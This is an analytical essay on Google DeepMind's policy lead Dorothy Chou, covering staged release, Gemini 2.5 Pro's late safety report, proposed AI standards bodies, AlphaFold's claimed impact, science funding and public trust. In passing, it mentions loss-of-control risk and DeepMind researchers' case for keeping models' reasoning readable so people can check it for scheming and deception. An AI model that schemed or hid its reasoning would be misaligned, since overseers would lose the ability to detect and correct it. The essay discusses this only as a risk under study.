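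The companion paper was a real contribution. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large review of AI risks, started from a later version of the paper's classification, partly because this line of work was among the most cited. Laura Weidinger, who worked on the companion paper, said that finding the risks had taken several kinds of expertise. Her experience suggests that Chou was too quick to treat scientists as the main people who can foresee risks.

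The year's delay fits Chou's account but is weaker evidence for it, because researchers also need time to evaluate a model and write up the results. DeepMind also had no plans to sell Gopher, according to Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*. A company gives up much less by holding back a research paper than by holding back a product while competitors sell theirs. Companies can also delay papers for worse reasons. DeepMind later made publishing harder, according to a press report quoted by Slashdot, and three former researchers said it was most reluctant to share work that could help competitors or make Gemini look bad.

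DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts about releasing AlphaFold, according to The Next Web's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023). The company had considered leaving out the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted with low confidence, but kept them on the experts' advice. Low confidence turned out to be a useful sign that a protein has no fixed shape. The people consulted were specialists rather than members of the public, and DeepMind made the final decision, but their advice changed what it released.

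DeepMind also has an internal committee of researchers, engineers, ethicists, and safety and policy staff, which discusses the risks of projects and which projects need outside advice. In *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly*, Ibrahim (2022) wrote that she formalised the group after becoming chief operating officer and let it meet several times before giving it a name or an objective. That may have encouraged candour, but it gives outsiders little basis for holding the group accountable.

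### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and assigned the combined company to build Gemini. Google was now competing directly with OpenAI for users, so DeepMind had more to lose from staged release.

In 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to test its most advanced models rigorously, to consider independent evaluations where appropriate and to be open about the process, including any role for governments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and experts who looked for one found nothing, according to *The Google DeepMind Protest* by the campaign group PauseAI. The first report came almost a month after the release and did not mention outside testing. Google later said it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, only after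 the release.

That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The wording of the commitments, especially the phrase "as appropriate", gave Google some discretion. A late report doesn't prove that the company skipped its own tests, and there is no evidence that the delay hurt anyone.

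Google had labelled the release experimental, and offering an experimental model to the public is close to what Chou meant by a beta test. Google also skipped an obvious step. The British institute exists to test such models and could have tested this one before the public used it. Chou's principle was sound, but Google was not obliged to follow it. She led public engagement at the time and had no known say in the release.

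Other promises were just as easy to withdraw. In 2023 DeepMind's operating principles still ruled out work on autonomous weapons. Google dropped its exclusion of weapons and surveillance in 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over the deal, argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that powerful people and institutions failed one after another to keep their ethical promises under pressure. Hassabis maintains that the company's principles have not changed. A company that can reinterpret its own rules may sincerely believe it has kept them, which is a good reason to put the important ones into law.

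### The charge of hobbling rivals

After the Guardian article, the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, accused Chou of wanting the law to hold back DeepMind's competitors. It called her employer an "incumbent, worried about the insurgents snapping at its heels". The passage it quoted does not support the accusation. In it, Chou asked venture capitalists to stop "bankrolling companies that prioritise novelty over safety and ethics" and praised Atomico's term sheets, which are voluntary private contracts.

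The institute was more accurate about her views as a whole. Chou had said on the podcast that she wanted this kind of change "scaled obviously through policy". But she also called more competition in AI a good thing, and in December 2023 she was due to discuss how founders could make themselves heard on policy, according to Outset Capital and Generally Intelligent's *Fireside Chat*.

Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to control, does not depend on anyone's motives. If a law required safety tests costing $2 million, Google would hardly notice, but a startup that had raised $5 million would have to spend 40% of it on the tests. The institute adds that existing companies can lobby but the future customers of companies not yet founded cannot, so politics produces too much regulation. But the people whom AI will harm are often just as scattered and unorganised,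 so by the same reasoning there will be too little regulation wherever companies would rather have none. Google and Meta have the money to press for that too. They launched a political fund focused on California, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*.

Legislators can reduce the danger by applying the most expensive rules only to the most capable models and by not letting companies choose their own examiners. Chou's proposals for public participation could also help, because they would involve people with no stake in incumbents or startups.

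### DeepMind's policy positions in 2026

DeepMind's position is now more specific than anything in Chou's article. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed an American standards body for the most advanced models. It would work like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision.

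Labs would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, which addresses Chou's fear that laws will become obsolete. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Models below the frontier, including those of most startups, would be exempt, which partly addresses the Adam Smith Institute's concern.

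The proposal addresses the worry about capture less well, because the industry would provide most of the money and help write the early tests. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. A former head of enforcement said some large firms found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the reviews compulsory.

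Hassabis would give board seats to independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. He did not mention seats for workers, patients or the historically excluded groups in Chou's article. He wrote that questions about values and the economy should not "be left to technologists alone", but technologists would make up most of the body that decides which models are safe enough to release. The public would have a say in the purpose of AI but very little influence over its release, where companies most need a check.

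Other laboratories have moved in the same direction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all wanted outside testing before release and a single American-led system instead of separate state laws. By September the three companies were working together on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is unclear why other countries would accept the body's rulings. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* raised this doubt about China in particular.

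Google did not join a more international effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments and companies signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six of those countries, adds a tenth company, and confirms that Google, Meta, China and the US had not signed.

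The signers accepted that everyone involved in AI is responsible according to their role, which is close to Chou's view. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and its promise of independent testing applies only "where appropriate". Similar wording gave Google wide discretion over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

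Google's absence does not show that it opposes these terms, since it may prefer a system led from Washington. Several of the terms resemble Hassabis's plan, but the Paris signers also promised to be able to shut down models during training and internal use. The reviews Hassabis proposed would begin only when a laboratory was preparing a release.

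## Communicating benefits and risks, and earning public trust

Laws can make companies keep their promises, but people also have to want what the companies are building before they give it a mandate. Chou's usual reason for wanting AI is science. On a 2024 Stockholm panel about AI investment, recorded by the podcast Billion Dollar Moves, she called chatbots and image generators "one angle" of the technology and said its scientific uses excited her most. Her main example, there and elsewhere, is AlphaFold.

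### AlphaFold and 200 million proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and many drugs work by fitting into part of the protein. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA fairly easily, but to find the shape, they usually have to grow crystals of the protein and fire X-rays at them, or freeze it and image it with an electron microscope. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the shapes that biologists had already found, and it predicts a new protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. In 2022 DeepMind released predictions for about 200 million proteins, nearly all of those known to science.

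Chou told Tech'ed Up that determining each protein structure used to take "four to five years of a Ph.D." and expensive machinery. In Stockholm she said it took four years, and that the release had condensed "over a billion years of research". At four years each, 200 million proteins would take 800 million years, and reaching a billion requires five years each.

Even four years is too high for an average. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures found by experiment, added roughly 14,000 entries in 2020, which at four years each would represent 56,000 years of doctoral work. Many entries show a familiar protein in a new state, such as with a drug attached, and take far less time. Chou's figure is reasonable for a difficult new protein, and some took much longer. But nobody would have spent four years on each of the 200 million proteins, because biologists could often work out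 a protein's shape from a similar one.

The predictions also vary in quality. The European Bioinformatics Institute, which hosts the database, rated about 35% of them highly accurate and another 45% good enough for many uses, leaving about 40 million that are less reliable. But according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *AI is changing science*, John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, said it predicted proteins with new kinds of fold about as accurately as others.

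Chou's favourite application is DeepMind's work with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit that develops medicines for illnesses with little commercial market. She told Christoff that one structure could have "a huge impact" on a disease affecting twice as many people as Covid had killed. She did not name the disease, but Existential Hope says the work targets Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, two parasitic infections concentrated in the Global South.

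A structure can show chemists where a drug might attach to one of the parasite's proteins. They still have to find a molecule that attaches there, make it, check that it isn't toxic and test it in patients, and most candidates fail. Chou was describing a possible effect, and she named no treatment that had reached a patient. The most concrete saving she has cited is in cooling Google's data centres, where she said in her 2024 interview that DeepMind had cut costs by about 30%.

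She was more careful in *Funding the Future of Science*, an interview with Tom Kalil for his organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, which sets up philanthropic funds for research. She described a "reality gap" between a prediction on a screen and something a doctor can use, and said a single experiment to close it can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The billion-year figure alone would have given listeners little idea of how much work remained. She wanted laboratory scientists to join a project before the predictions arrived, and proposed a shared database of failed experiments so that others could learn from them.

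### The risks she names

Chou is most specific about bias. In the 2024 interview, she described trying an index of AI-generated images. It depicted Scarlett Johansson accurately, but returned "fairly brutalist" depictions of a Black woman for Serena Williams and fetish images for Gemma Chan. She also mentioned people whose phones don't recognise their voices. In Stockholm, she cited DeepMind's research on fairness towards people who differ in ways that aren't visible, such as sexuality, and on how laboratories in richer countries might overlook everyone else.

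She also names misinformation and the danger that AI will entrench existing power. She says much less about other deliberate misuse, such as using AI to plan attacks. But she did admit in Stockholm that companies may be unable to fix some faults soon. Responsible disclosure typically gives a company 90 days to repair a security flaw, whereas an AI problem "might require three more years of research". She asked what it would be responsible to release in that case, but did not answer. The company would have to decide whether the public should live with a known fault for three years, and her public mandate ought to cover that kind of decision.

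Chou says almost nothing in her published statements about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend and they cannot stop it. The Stockholm moderator raised the 2023 warning about extinction and asked Chou and Sandro Gianella, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe and the Middle East, whether companies had dealt with it. Gianella answered that the choice between advancing AI and keeping it safe was a false one, and that research into how models work could serve both. The moderator then asked Chou whether OpenAI had released its technology too soon. She talked about bias, DeepMind's list of harms from language models, and how licensing rules had changed the music industry, but did not return to extinction.

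The fact that Chou didn't address loss of control on one panel proves little, since the moderator had moved on. Designing with AI's highlights from its hour-long 2024 interview with her, *Renegotiating the social contract*, include accessibility, the backlash against diversity programmes, and conflicts between business and human needs. They don't mention loss of control either, but they are the interviewer's favourite moments and a poor guide to everything she said.

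Her colleagues have been much more direct:

- DeepMind's 145-page paper on artificial general intelligence warned of threats that could permanently destroy humanity, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025).
- Hassabis told Eadicicco and Stewart of CNN that he worried more about misuse and about controlling autonomous models than about AI taking jobs.
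- Lila Ibrahim, now the company's chief AI readiness officer, said the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to discuss it, as Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reported.
- On the website of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes the company's essays on AGI, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping AI systems' reasoning readable so that people can check it for scheming and deception.

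Chou's emphasis can reasonably be defended. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that researchers with limited resources should deal first with the harms AI already causes, partly because improvements in AI seemed to have slowed. Later models disproved the slowdown, but biased hiring tools still harm people now. Also, Chou's expertise is in policy, not in controlling AI systems, so she may sensibly have left that subject to colleagues.

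This defence is weaker for someone seeking a public mandate. A patient told only about the scar has not really consented to an operation if the surgeon also knows of a small risk of death. Chou has said that people need to discuss AI's risks as well as its benefits. But when she described DeepMind's policy priorities in 2024, she defined closing the "knowledge gap" partly as helping people understand AI's applications "in its best form". People asked to accept AI also need to know how harmful it could be at its worst, especially when the company itself takes that possibility seriously.

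### Who pays for science, and who gains

To address the risk that only a few people will benefit, Chou proposes changing how science is funded. In Renaissance Philanthropy's *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*, she and her DeepMind colleague Zoë Brammer wrote that a company doing this kind of science often needs $5 million to $10 million just to show that its idea could work, which is too much risk for most venture capitalists. In Stockholm she said that investors who take the path of least resistance end up funding "personalized soda drinks" before anything in health or climate. A friend of hers had left DeepMind to start a mental health company, and hundreds of venture firms turned her down even though she had paying customers.

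Chou and Brammer propose blended finance, which combines government, philanthropic and private money so that each funder takes the risks it can best bear. For a new medicine, a government might pay for a large public dataset and for training scientists, since no single investor could capture the returns. Philanthropists would pay to test the AI's predictions in a laboratory, a stage too applied for a research grant and too uncertain for an investor. Venture capitalists would pay for expansion once the tests had succeeded, and wealthy individuals or crowdfunding would fill any gaps.

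Private investors may never invest if the patients are poor. For such cases, Chou suggested hybrid funding such as recoverable grants, which a company repays if it succeeds. Another tool is the advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that meets agreed standards. In 2009, governments, the Gates Foundation and international bodies committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. Chou and Brammer credit this with speeding up distribution by five years and saving about 700,000 lives by 2020. That would be roughly $2,100 a life, not counting the other costs of buying and delivering the vaccines. But GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished developing their vaccines by 2009, so the commitment is better evidence that guaranteed demand increases production of a vaccine than that it leads companies to invent one.

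DeepMind and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, have started to put some of this into practice with a $30 million AI for Science challenge. They hope to repeat AlphaFold's success in other fields. Chou told Kalil that this success had depended on three conditions. Scientists had a clear measure of success, because an international competition, CASP, tested predictions against structures the entrants had not seen. They also had decades of shared data in the Protein Data Bank, which began in 1971. Finally, the researchers were patient and willing to work across disciplines.

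All three conditions mattered, but her list leaves out Google's money and computing power. A university group with the same data, test and patience would have struggled to match them. The second condition is also the hardest to reproduce, because the archive took half a century of mostly public work to build.

The strongest objection to her plan concerns who profits from that public work. One reader replied to the essay that the public had built the archive but the economic gains were going to private companies, and thought the essay's phrase "return on innovation" avoided the word "enclosure". Margonelli (2025) cites a similar complaint from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, that society has socialised the risks of innovation while private companies keep the rewards. Margonelli suggests that research might one day carry a label reading "Paid for by Taxpayers", though reconnecting science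 with public benefit would take deeper commitments than branding.

DeepMind can fairly say that it gave AlphaFold's predictions away. It was less generous with AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, which also predicts how proteins interact with drugs. It first published no code, then released it for non-commercial use only, while Isomorphic Labs, a drug company with the same owner, could use the system commercially. Chou and Brammer want publicly funded data and tools to come with licences that let startups build on them freely, but they do not ask companies that profit from public data to share their own models on the same terms.

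With blended finance, a government could instead give a company data or money in return for a share of the profits, a limit on the price of any resulting drug, or a promise to publish the results. Chou's recoverable grants partly do this, but the government gets back only the original money, however valuable the company becomes. By her and Brammer's figures, the US energy agency ARPA-E had put about $2.9 billion into more than 475 projects, which then attracted over $7.6 billion from private investors. These figures show that investors found the projects attractive, but they don't measure how much taxpayers got back.

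The public also has no stated role in choosing what to fund. Chou told Kalil that a good "grand challenge" is a problem suited to AI, with scientists ready to share data and an affordable way to test the results. By those criteria, a disease that doctors have studied for decades will usually rank above one they have neglected. Data is often scarcest for the historically excluded groups she worries about, so the criteria could reproduce the gaps she wants to fill. Letting patients help choose is practical. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance has brought patients, carers and clinicians together since 2004 to agree on priorities for medical research.

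### Biotechnology's mistake

In 2026 Chou warned on the Existential Hope podcast that AI companies were about to repeat a mistake the biotechnology industry had made with the public. Foresight Institute's *Dorothy Chou On How tech can earn public trust* links this warning to her view that the technology industry has never been good at talking to the people it builds for. Neither the podcast's notes nor the Foresight Institute summary identifies the mistake. The best-known candidate is the introduction of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe.

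In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The public suddenly had little trust in official promises about food. Later that year, American soya that Monsanto had genetically modified to survive its weedkiller began arriving in Europe, mixed with ordinary soya, and shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. Yet a purée made from GM tomatoes sold well in British supermarkets in the same period. It was clearly labelled and cost less than its rivals, so people could see what they were choosing and how they benefited.

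The history of GM crops supports Chou's argument for a public mandate if the mistake was to introduce a product without giving people a choice. It gives less support to the idea that companies just need to explain themselves better. In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation?, with hundreds of local meetings. Many who attended already opposed GM crops, but the organisers also recruited smaller groups of people who had not volunteered. These people also grew more worried about the risks as they learned more.

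The plant geneticist Leyser observed in *Plant genetics* that GM crops remain contentious even though almost everyone accepts the same broad aims for food, including a fair distribution of risks and benefits. Chou hopes to start AI policy from shared goals such as accuracy and fairness, but people may agree on those quickly and then argue about who should own the systems and who may refuse them.

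AI companies have an advantage over the companies behind GM soya because many people choose to use a chatbot and can judge its benefits for themselves. GM soya mainly helped farmers and the firms that supplied them. AI is more like GM soya when an employer, a hospital or a government chooses the system and everyone else has to accept that choice.

### What people distrust

Scientists and companies often hope that useful discoveries will win people over. Axios' *AI's scientific path to trust* (2024) reports that researchers at a forum that DeepMind and the Royal Society held in London that year said AI's discoveries could build trust, but warned against moving too fast. Gianella told the Stockholm audience that AI companies' "social license" would depend largely on solving real problems.

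AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024, but an October 2026 poll by the research centre AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast. The poll does not show why, and opinion might have been worse without AlphaFold. But someone can admire AlphaFold and still think companies are releasing chatbots too quickly, so more news about proteins would not necessarily change that person's mind.

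*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a British survey of about 3,500 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, gives a better idea of the reasons. Half did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values, and 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Most (83%) were also concerned about public bodies sharing their data with private companies to train AI, which is a difficulty for a funding plan that depends on public datasets.

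These answers support Chou's demand for participation more than her complaint about communication. Better explanations help when people have misunderstood something, such as whether a chatbot's answers are reliable, but they help less when people doubt a company's motives. The Adam Smith Institute, for example, read Chou's own words and still suspected a commercial motive.

Sometimes critics fully understand a company's conduct and object to it. The experts who looked for Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report knew what Google had promised in Seoul, and explaining those commitments better would only have made the missing report more obvious.
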